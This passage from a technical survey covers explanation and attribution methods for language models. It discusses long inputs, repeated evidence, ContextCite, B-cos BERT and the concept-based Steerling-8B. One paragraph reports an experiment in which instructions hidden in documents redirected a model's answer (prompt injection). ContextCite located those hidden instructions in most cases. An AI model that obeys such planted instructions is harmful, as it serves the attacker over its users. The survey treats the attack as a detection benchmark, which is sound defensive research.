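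Explicitly telling readers to imitate the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the score. The clearest gains came from a task with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a reader's own knowledge helps less. The researchers caution that their results are consistent with readers taking a shortcut but don't prove that the readers ignored the explanations.

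One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", but this creates a new shortcut. The researchers built an explanation that only linked each anonymous label to its real name. It revealed nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every genuine method of the same kind. Replacing the names inside the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a list of words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" identifies the class just as well.

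These two faults push scores in opposite directions. If the reader can solve the task alone, even a good explanation has little room to help and can look useless. An explanation that gives away information about the task can score well without describing the model. The passage sentences in Hong and Roth's test may have this second fault. The tables used by Mayne and colleagues are less prone to the first, because their score counts only improvement over a reader without the explanation.

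The researchers recommend including more of the model's mistakes in the test, since knowing the task isn't enough to predict them. They also recommend a baseline explanation that reveals the label but is otherwise empty, several readers with separate results for each, enough repetitions for stable estimates, and tasks that the readers can't already solve. The swapped explanations and random sentences from the other studies are also worth adding. The largest reader in their experiments had about 15 billion parameters, and none of the readers reasoned before answering, so stronger readers might make better use of explanations.

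### From model readers to human readers

When a language model predicts better with an explanation, the explanation contains information that the model can use, but a person may not be able to use it. Eight weights were too many for people in the apartment experiment, but a program could use them to calculate every price exactly. A language model can also process 135 words of explanation for each of 7,000 questions, which would tire a person, and it has already learned which symptoms suggest heart disease.

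A finding that explanations don't help a language model doesn't carry over to people either. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has much more to learn from an explanation than a model that has seen thousands of similar reviews. People also make mistakes reading explanations, such as trusting a short list of words because it is easy to read, and there is no reason to expect a language model to make the same ones.

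Hong and Roth say it is an open question whether model readers match human readers. Their results give reason for doubt, because GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 made the same prediction only 29% of the time when given the same top sentences for Llama's answers. Model readers are probably most useful as a first step, to rule out explanations that do no better than a random or swapped one, so that researchers can use their limited time with human participants on the rest.

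## How long inputs change an explanation

Most of the experiments so far used short inputs, such as a film-review sentence, a hotel review or a row of a table. People also give language models whole contracts, research papers and pages of search results, which are harder to explain. Long inputs have more features to test and are more likely to contain the same fact twice. Each token also tends to have a smaller effect on the answer, and the finished explanation can be too long to read. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

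### The number of runs

At a thousand model runs per second, computing exact Shapley values takes about a second for 10 features, which have 1,024 subsets, and about 12 days for 30 features. With 1,000 features there are about 10<sup>301</sup> subsets, too many for any computer to run.

Leave-one-out needs only one run per feature, plus one for the full input. But a longer text has more words to remove, and each run on it takes longer. If run time is proportional to length, doubling the text makes word-by-word leave-one-out take about four times as long.

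*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) mentions three ways to reduce the computation leave-one-out needs. Caching reuses what a text-generating model computed for the sentences before the deleted one, such as the first 89 when sentence 90 of 100 is deleted. On average, this saves about half the work. Hierarchical attribution scores large blocks of text, then the sentences in the highest-scoring block. If 1,024 sentences form 32 blocks of 32, that takes 32 runs for the blocks and 32 for the sentences. A proxy model replaces the large model and needs less computation, but this is safe only if removing text affects both models' outputs similarly. The paper studies how few runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, assuming that the model's output is stable.

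Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *TracLLM* that on long inputs, Shapley values and similar methods perform worse than they could, take too much computation, or both. TracLLM speeds them up with an informed search for the passages that matter.

Another option is to train an explanation method in advance, so that explaining a response takes no further runs of the language model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a scoring network to tell a model's real prompt–response pairs from mismatched ones, then uses it to train a second network that picks out the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of a response. However, Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational rather than causal. It learns which prompt sentences usually go with which responses, so it could select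 a sentence that fits the answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

### ContextCite

A widely cited method for finding the sentences behind an answer comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It resembles LIME but uses sentences as features:

1. Split the text into $d$ sentences.
2. Make $n$ copies, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
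3. For each copy, compute the probability that the model gives to its original answer, or to one statement in it, and convert this to log-odds $y_i$.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that each copy kept.

The fit minimises, up to a scaling factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_jv_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ kept sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ are the scores. The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, so the surrogate is sparse. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every copy the same weight, however much text it is missing.

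In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 copies of the text, while an ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine 98 weights and a constant. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and removing both lowered the answer's log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

This small number of copies is enough because only a few sentences affect the answer. Known results on sparse regression show that the number of copies needed grows with $k\log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that affect the answer and $d$ is the total number of sentences. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 multiplies the number of copies by only 1.5, but doubling the number of sentences that affect the answer doubles it.

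Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the scores' comprehensiveness, which is how much the log-probability of the answer fell when they removed the top one, three or five sentences. They also removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores correctly ranked those removals by their effect. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its scores improved further with 64, 128 and 256 copies.

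Whether this is cheaper than leave-one-out depends on the length of the text and the number of copies. The last two columns compare the number of runs for an average text, so a value above 1 means that leave-one-out takes more runs:

| Dataset | Average sentences | Most sentences | Leave-one-out runs ÷ 32 | Leave-one-out runs ÷ 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN DailyMail) | 32.4 | 172 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
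| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 36.0 | 95 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Several short documents (HotpotQA) | 42.0 | 94 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| Wikipedia articles (Natural Questions) | 103.3 | 353 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA) | 165.8 | 872 | 5.2 | 0.65 |

With 32 copies, ContextCite needs no fewer runs than leave-one-out on an average news article, but 27 times fewer on the longest Wikipedia article. With 256 copies, it needs more runs than leave-one-out on the average text of every dataset. ContextCite can score higher than leave-one-out only when the test removes several sentences, because leave-one-out has already tried removing each sentence on its own.

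These texts are short by current standards, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues excluded any that didn't fit in Llama 3's window of 8,192 tokens with room for the answer. The method's scores also predicted the effect of random removals less accurately for single words than for sentences. The researchers suggest that this is because more words than sentences matter to a given statement, or because words depend on one another more strongly.

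### When the text repeats itself

Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 if it can read either or both of them and 0.10 if it can read neither. Leave-one-out has the same trouble as with "superb" and "excellent", and gives each passage a score of 0. For the Shapley value, whichever passage comes first raises the probability by 0.85 and the other adds nothing, so each gets

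$$\tfrac12 \times 0.85 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.425$$

When either of two passages is enough to produce the model's answer, a counterfactual made by deleting passages has to remove both. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of zero, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting that passage alone, and Shapley values correctly divide the total effect between them. But a reader who sees two zeros could easily conclude that the model ignored the passages.

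A linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds with equal weights, as in ContextCite but without the penalty, gives each passage a coefficient of 2.57. It predicts a probability of 0.84 with one passage removed and 0.29 with both removed, but the true values are 0.95 and 0.10. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sentences contain the same information.

The problem quickly gets worse as the fact is repeated more. With $m$ copies, each copy has a Shapley value of $0.85/m$ and a weight of $0.85/2^{m-1}$ in an equal-weight linear surrogate, this time fitted to the probability.

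| Passages stating the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear surrogate | Chance that 32 random removals never delete them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.053 | 36% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.002 | 97% |

If every altered text still contains a copy of the fact, the probability stays at 0.95 and every passage gets a weight of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold back a few altered texts and check the surrogate's predictions on them. This wouldn't help much with ten copies, because the held-back texts would almost certainly contain the fact too, and the surrogate would appear perfect.

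In one example from the ContextCite paper, Llama 3 8B had to say which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, given his Wikipedia article. It answered correctly, but the highest score of any sentence was 0.039, which means that removing that sentence changes the odds of that answer by about 4%. The model may have known the answer from its training, or the article may mention his party many times. ContextCite gives low scores in both cases. Running the model once without the article would distinguish between them.

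If the user knows which passages repeat one another, removing them together solves the problem. Otherwise a search has to try combinations, and 100 passages make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Hierarchical attribution doesn't avoid the problem when two copies are in different blocks, because removing either block alone has no effect and the search discards both.

### Discounting what other passages already say

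Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE that deliberately discounts redundant text. If $C_i$ is a passage, $C_{\setminus i}$ the rest of the input and $\hat T$ the model's next token, the score is

$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i;\hat T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\hat T \mid C_{\setminus j})}$$

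Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the passage reduces uncertainty about the next token for someone who already knows the rest of the input.

They illustrate the aim with a person who asks for directions to a café. Two people give the same advice, and they want the first to get the credit and the second almost none. But the formula gives both advisers zero because each repeats the other, as the paper's own result on exact duplicates shows. They also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves all existing scores unchanged, but the score of the passage it copies drops to zero.

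In our example, RISE therefore gives the same answer as leave-one-out. The experiments are too small to establish much more. In a test of GPT-2 on 30 prompts, RISE and leave-one-out had the same average results to every digit reported. Another test used 20 question-answering items with repeated text and measured how much the credit was split between duplicates, where lower is better. Attention weights scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a perturbation method 0.73.

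An older method gives all the credit to one copy. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, start with only the word before the one to be predicted and extend the visible text backwards, one token at a time, up to 1,023 tokens. At each length $c$ they compare the model's prediction with its prediction from the longest text:

$$D_c = \sum_w p_{\max}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\max}(w)}{p_c(w)}$$

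The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $D_c$ is zero when the two predictions are the same. A token's score is the drop in $D_c$ when that token is added to the context. If we treat the answer in our example as a single token and group all other tokens together, $D_c$ falls from about 2.0 to 0 once the context includes the later passage, so that passage gets the full score and the earlier one gets zero. Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score shows a token is important only given the text that follows it, not on its own.

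The method takes fairly little compute, because one run over a stretch of text yields a prediction at every position in it. Covering every word of a document at every length takes about one run per token. On eight documents, with two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, scores fell roughly as a power of the distance from the predicted word. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens. GPT-J's predictions of names, however, kept improving with longer contexts. Distant words can also matter in particular cases. For example, "owl" and "swooped" helped to predict "birds" several sentences later.

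### Interactions among many passages

A method that scores groups of features can represent the repeated fact exactly. In the surrogate that Kang and colleagues use for SPEX, the example needs a constant of 0.7375 and coefficients of −0.2125 each for the first passage, the second passage and the pair. A surrogate without the pair's coefficient, which is as large as the other two, must give the wrong output for at least one combination of passages kept or removed.

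Finding the groups of features that matter is hard because a text with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX uses a decoding algorithm from communications engineering, where such algorithms recover a message from a limited number of noisy measurements. This works only if most groups have coefficients near zero.

Two copies of a fact satisfy this condition, but many copies don't. With $m$ copies, every group of them has a coefficient of the same size, $0.85/2^m$. Five copies produce 31 groups with coefficients of 0.027, and ten produce 1,023 groups with coefficients below 0.001. The boosted trees that Butler and colleagues use as an intermediate step could express the rule "the model needs at least one of these ten passages" in one chain of ten checks. Turning the trees into a list of groups would bring back the 1,023 terms, so a user might be better off reading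 the tree.

### A smaller effect for each token

Even without repetition, a single token usually matters less in a long text, partly because attention averages over tokens and each token's share tends to shrink as the text grows.

This makes scores harder to estimate. Suppose each of $n$ tokens adds the same amount $w$ to the log-odds, and each of $N$ altered copies keeps a random half of them. The simplest estimate of a token's score is the average output of the copies that keep it minus the average of the copies that drop it. The other tokens come and go at random too, which gives the estimate a standard error of about

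$$w\sqrt{n/N}$$

With LIME's default of 5,000 perturbed copies, the error is 14% of a token's effect for a text of 100 tokens and 141% for a text of 10,000. A regression can remove this noise for 100 tokens by accounting for all of them at once, but not for 10,000, because there are more unknown weights than copies.

*Focus-LIME* (2026) found that on two sets of long documents, CUAD (contracts) and Qasper (research papers), removing the features that standard LIME ranked highest hardly changed the model's output. The paper calls this problem attribution dilution. Its own method keeps most of the text fixed and varies only the features that a cheaper model picks as relevant. This method found features with a larger effect in the same documents, so the weak result was at least partly due to LIME, and not just to the lack of a small set of features that mattered. The results were about as good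 as when the model being explained picked the features.

Keeping text fixed brings back the problem of repetition. If the fixed part contains one copy of a fact, removing the other copy has no effect, so that copy gets a score of zero even though the model would use it if it were the only one.

Dilution is consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that a few sentences usually explain an answer. A 20-word sentence can determine the answer even if removing any one of its words wouldn't change it. Scoring sentences instead of words reduces noise and takes fewer runs, and a top-scoring sentence was also far more informative to model readers than a top-scoring word.

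A single sentence that strongly affects the answer is easy to find even in a long text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make a model give a different answer (prompt injection). With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack worked. With Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases on two sets of about 20 examples each.

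### Answers written in several steps

Long answers add a complication because later sentences depend on earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source text gives his year of birth but not his age. Once the model has written the first sentence, it no longer needs the source to write the second, so ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence.

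Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the prompt's influence through the model's own text. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each sentence of the prompt and each earlier sentence of the answer affects each new sentence. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each new sentence add up to 1. The prompt's total influence is the sum over all paths from the prompt to the final sentence.

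Suppose the first sentence of an answer gets 0.9 of its influence from prompt sentence A and 0.1 from prompt sentence B. The second answer sentence gets 0.8 from the first and 0.2 directly from B. B is the only prompt sentence that directly influences the second answer sentence. When influence through the first answer sentence is included, A contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and B contributes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

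Walker and Ewetz compared the graphs with direct scores for five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In deletion tests on the prompt sentences, the graphs did better than the direct scores in all 80 comparisons in the main results. Their area under the deletion curve was 16% lower on average for maths problems and 11% lower for the other two tasks.

They also measured coverage on the maths problems, meaning the share of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The graphs did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With leave-one-out scores for Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44. This is weaker evidence, because a method that spreads credit evenly over the right sentences would score well even if the model had relied mostly on one of them.

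The scaling step makes the influences on each sentence add up to 1, which is misleading when the model learned the answer in training and doesn't need the prompt. The full credit is still divided among the sentences in the model's context, so tiny scores such as 0.039 in the Askin example would become large shares. Setting negative scores to zero also hides sentences that counted against the answer. However, Walker and Ewetz report that their results got worse when they dropped either the scaling or the zeroing.

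### Explanations too long to read

A longer text either lengthens the explanation or reduces the share of the text that it covers. Ten highlighted words are 5% of a 200-word review and 0.2% of a 5,000-word report. A short list loses little if a few parts of the text produce most of the effect on the model's output, but if the effect is spread evenly across the report, the ten words account for almost none of it. Users can't tell which is the case from the list alone, so they also need to know how much of the total effect the listed words account for.

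Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B judge whether its own answers were right, using either the whole text or only the highest-scored sentences, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The model told right answers from wrong ones substantially better with only the highest-scored sentences. The researchers didn't test people, who have the most to gain from a shorter text. People struggled with eight weights in the apartment experiment, so a few sentences seems a reasonable target, but that experiment varied the number of weights, not the length of a text.

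### Changing the length and nothing else

None of these studies lengthens the input for a fixed model and task and measures whether explanations become less faithful or harder for people to use. The closest is *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which compares contexts of 80 and 640 words for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2B. When the models predicted the next word, the most important words were largely the same at both lengths. When the researchers used the models to predict people's brain activity, the Jaccard overlap between the important words was below 0.1, except for very large sets of words, and the rank correlation was only about 0.44. This comparison measures stability, so it doesn't show that the explanations became less faithful. The model may have used different words once it could see more text.

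*MMLongCite* (2025) tests models that read images and text and cite evidence for their answers, comparing four ranges of input length within each task. On nearly all tasks, citation accuracy fell faster with length than answer accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro hardly declined, while open models declined steeply on tasks that required locating precise evidence. A citation can be correct without being what the model relied on, so citation accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

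Other comparisons change something else along with length. Film reviews are longer than sentence pairs, but they are also used for a different task, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' five datasets differ in both length and task. Lai and colleagues found less agreement between models on longer texts, but some of that decline was due to a drop in chance overlap.

The number of subsets and the zero scores for repeated facts follow from the definitions, so they don't need an experiment. The evidence that LIME fails on long documents is good but covers only two datasets. How much length matters to human readers is mostly guesswork.

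A direct test would start with questions about short passages and lengthen the passages either by adding unrelated sentences or by repeating the evidence in other words. Adding the same number of sentences in both cases would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having more features. The researchers would compare each explanation with random ones of the same size, and could ask people to predict the model's answers from it. They would also need to check that the model still gives the same answer, because extra text can change the model's behaviour as well as the explanation. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered questions better when it saw only the highest-scored sentences. Walker and Ewetz already pad their maths problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence.", so a simple first experiment would be to run the same problems with none, ten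 and a hundred of these.

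## Language models built to be easier to explain

Developers usually train a language model to predict well and leave others to explain it afterwards. Some researchers instead try to build in the properties that make a word-count classifier easy to explain. A logistic regression on word counts adds up one contribution per word, responds sensibly when words are missing, and gives each word the same weight in every review. A language model can't keep the fixed weights, because they don't account for how "not" changes the meaning of "good" in "not good", but it might keep the other two properties.

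### A linear summary for each input

A layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a constant. For any single input, you can write the whole network as $W(x)\,x + b(x)$, where the weights $W(x)$ and the constant $b(x)$ depend on the input. The first term splits into one score per token, as in a logistic regression, but $b(x)$ is not part of any token's score.

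Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapt a design from computer vision to BERT and two related models. They delete the constants and replace each multiplication by weights with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0). Ordinary multiplication gives 3. The cosine is 0.6, so with $B = 1.5$, the value used in the main experiments, the result shrinks to 2.3. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point the same way as the input, lose nothing and give 5. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task, which should leave less noise in the explanations.

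Without the constants, the token scores add up exactly to the model's output. But an exact summary of one output doesn't predict what happens when the input changes. For example, the toy model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ also has no constants. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, its summary is $1\cdot x_1 + 0\cdot x_2$, which correctly gives 1. Yet setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output to 0. The summary holds $W(x)$ fixed, but in a B-cos transformer $W(x)$ includes the attention weights, which depend on the input. If "not" works mainly by changing how much attention other words get, its score can miss that effect.

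So the scores still need testing. Wang and colleagues measured comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over masking the top 10% to 90% of tokens:

| | News topics | Film reviews (IMDb) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos scores on B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Best other method on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Best method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

They emphasise the gap between the first and last rows, which averages 14.6 points. But those rows describe two different models, and comprehensiveness isn't comparable between models. Within B-cos BERT, the lead averages 8.7 points, which is still substantial. In a second test, they joined two texts with different labels and measured how much of the positive score for each label fell on the text with that label. B-cos scores beat every other method on news and hate speech. On film reviews they got 70.3%,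 slightly less than the 71.3% for Shapley values on ordinary BERT.

The researchers report that the conversion lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on news and hate speech, although their ablation table shows a drop from 80.8% to 78.6% on hate speech. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%. Shanto and colleagues' linear support vector machine on TF-IDF features reached 89.6% on IMDb. Small differences between separate studies mean little, but someone who can accept B-cos BERT's accuracy on film reviews could probably use the linear model, whose weights need no conversion. Further pre-training on Wikipedia raised B-cos BERT's accuracy to 91.8% but took about ten times as many training steps.

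Five students also rated explanations of 50 short texts. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those from three other methods applied to ordinary BERT, and they agreed with the B-cos explanations more. Both differences were statistically significant. These ratings measure plausibility, and the students did not have to predict the model's answers. In the study of machine-text detectors, people rated LIME highest but predicted the detectors' answers less accurately after reading its explanations.

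A larger $B$ gives shorter explanations because the model relies on fewer words, and this can make the model worse. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" had a toxic label. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of these posts toxic, the B-cos version labelled 57%, and a version with $B = 2.5$ labelled 74%. The conversion strengthened the bias, although the explanations make such a bias easier to spot.

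### A language model with named concepts

Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which generates text. The company Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 1.35 trillion tokens.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to restore a random share of a text's tokens after they are replaced with a mask token. To write, it starts from a block of 64 masks and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about. Because Steerling is trained on texts with gaps, the objection that masking words produces texts unlike a model's training data does not apply to it. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers on masked texts for the same reason. When Guide Labs later trained Steerling to follow instructions, it masked parts of the user's messages as well as the answers, so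 that the model would stay used to gaps in its prompt.

The other change restores a sum. Just before Steerling chooses a token, a "concept module" splits its internal representation into contributions from concepts. The logit $\ell_y$ of a candidate token $y$, which is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities, becomes

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

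Here $k_i$ is how active the named concept $i$ is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model has learned a list of numbers $K_i$ for that concept and a list $W_y$ for the token. The second sum does the same for unnamed concepts, which the model forms by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual, the part that the concepts don't account for.

Suppose the candidate is "goal". The concept "football" has an activation of 0.8 and adds 2.0 to the logit per unit of activation, so it contributes 1.6. If "law courts" contributes −0.1, the unnamed concepts 0.9 and the residual 0.3, the logit is the sum of the four, 2.7.

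Steerling has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. To get the names, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. In a check on 34 concepts, people rated how well each generated name fitted the words most typical of that concept. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that the names make sense, but the check didn't test how Steerling uses the concepts.

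### What the scores predict

Guide Labs sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output. The model's training must also have covered the altered inputs or internal states that the intervention produces, because otherwise its response to them may be arbitrary.

Concept scores meet the first condition exactly for edits made in the concept module. If you set "football" to zero and leave everything else there alone, the logit of "goal" falls by 1.6. Exactness alone is easy to achieve, however. Since $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over, the parts would add up even if the concepts were random. Guide Labs recognises that a large residual would leave the sum exact but practically empty, so it measures the share of each logit that comes from concepts:

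$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

The average share was 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 after it. These figures include unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of an answer the named ones explain. Contributions that cancel out also inflate them. For example, if the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 0.91, even though the logit of 1 equals the residual. A measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts also worsened from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training, so the split of credit between them may have become less clear.

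The scores for input tokens have weaker support. Guide Labs defines a token's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token, which is leave-one-out, but computes it with integrated gradients, starting from the mask. The two methods can disagree, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the mask and the real word, although the model was trained only on masks and real words. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics compares input scores with the measured effect of masking a token.

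The second condition proved important when Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's numbers to its internal representations. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried. Steerling's training had not included such injections. After four short training phases with injected concepts and further general training, the steering score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, about the same as the 1.16 the earlier version scored when the researchers put the concept in the prompt. Steering also adds the concept in earlier layers, and later layers can transform it, so the exact sum in the concept module doesn't predict the full effect.

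A reader would still face up to 32 named and 128 unnamed contributions for every token, and people in the apartment experiment did badly with eight weights. Guide Labs didn't test whether people who read concept scores can predict Steerling's answers.

### What the model gives up

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The table shows average scores in percent over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

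| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the others, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. The gap is 26% for the instruction-trained versions, which are closer to what people use.

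The table can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability, because Steerling also had less computing power and generates text by diffusion. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored about 10 points higher on the base benchmarks. A fair test would compare the same model trained with and without the concept module. Guide Labs did this for smaller models and concluded that the module has a small effect on how performance scales, and that this effect stays the same as models get larger.

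The smallest models are a poor guide, though, because the module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in a model with 10 million other parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. Guide Labs acknowledges that this distorts the fitted trends, which predicted a loss (prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72.

Too much masking can also harm the model. Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked about halfway through the main training run and then fell by roughly a quarter. By then the schedule was hiding more than half of each text. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with masking rates spread evenly between light and heavy, helped raise the score from 30% to 46%.

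Guide Labs also argues that fixing the concepts and the meaning of "absent" in advance helps with the Rashomon effect, because explanations from every training run then use the same vocabulary. The concepts' contributions could still differ between runs, and comparing several trained copies of the model, as Bogaert and colleagues did with CamemBERT, would show by how much.

### Counting and copying

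A more radical approach drops the neural network. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the last few words in a large collection of text, and these counts explain its prediction. If a context is rare, the model falls back on a shorter one. An n-gram model can't learn a new name from the text it is reading, but a lookup can fix this by searching for an earlier place with the same words and copying what came next. Once a contract has mentioned "Meridian Holdings", the lookup predicts "Holdings" after "Meridian" and points to the earlier mention as the explanation.

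Transformers learn a similar lookup by themselves, in pairs of attention layers called induction heads. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that such a circuit also performs versions of the smoothing that classical n-gram models use to handle rare contexts. But transformers don't learn the lookup perfectly. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports that building n-gram lookups into a transformer of around 340 million parameters lowered its perplexity by 6.7%. That result doesn't measure how well counts and lookups would do alone.

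There are good reasons to expect them to do much worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> four-word contexts. Steerling's main training corpus has about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> tokens, so it could contain at most one in five million of these contexts. Most of the missing ones are gibberish, but many are ordinary sentences that nobody has written yet.

An n-gram model also ignores everything before its short window, whereas Cífka and Liutkus found that most of the improvement in neural models' predictions came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens. Matching similar contexts instead of identical ones would help, but then the measure of similarity has to be explained, and good measures tend to come from neural networks.

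### Should people use simple models instead?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be as good as the model, so a separate, simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs. Han and colleagues proved a precise version of this point, that no linear explanation of a non-linear model is accurate on every input. Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when each column of the data has a clear meaning.

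The credit study by AlMarri and colleagues fits her argument fairly well. Boosted trees predicted loan repayment better than all three language models, so a lender who chose a language model would have had less accurate predictions that were also harder to explain. Boosted trees aren't transparent either, but there is little reason to think an additive model would have done much worse on a dataset with 21 columns.

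The usual reply is that many tasks have no interpretable model. No logistic regression can summarise a contract or answer a question about it. Steerling weakens this reply only a little. Its sum covers the last step of the computation, and the transformer that sets how active "football" is is as hard to explain as any other. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable. Steerling beat only two base models in the table, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both more than two years old.

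I think the reply is right for open-ended writing but often a poor excuse elsewhere. Many uses of language models amount to sorting texts into categories, where the performance lost by using a simple model can be measured. A linear support vector machine scored 3.4 points lower than RoBERTa on IMDb, and a logistic regression scored about 7 points lower than CamemBERT on French newspaper articles. Whether that is too much depends on how serious a mistake would be and on whether anyone will use the explanation. A simple model also has to be small enough to understand. The linear "student" that helped people edit reviews for BERT did so with a list of 40 words, not its full set of weights.

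### Who has checked the claims

All the evidence above for B-cos models and Steerling comes from the teams that built them. Wang and colleagues chose the tests and the competing methods, and didn't compare their models with other models designed to be explainable. Guide Labs built the concept library, trained the model that labels the text, and designed or chose the four interpretability metrics. Human raters took part in some checks, but a language model scored steering and how well Steerling's concepts match their names.

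Guide Labs has released the base and instruction-trained models along with what is needed for attribution and steering, so outsiders can run better tests. They could mask each token of a prompt and compare the change in the logit with the token's score, and recompute the concept share with only the named concepts. Karvonen and colleagues' test, in which a reader judges which edits to a prompt will change the answer, would also suit Steerling. A list of active concepts could easily fail this test as their tools did, by leaving out the link between the edited feature and the behaviour.
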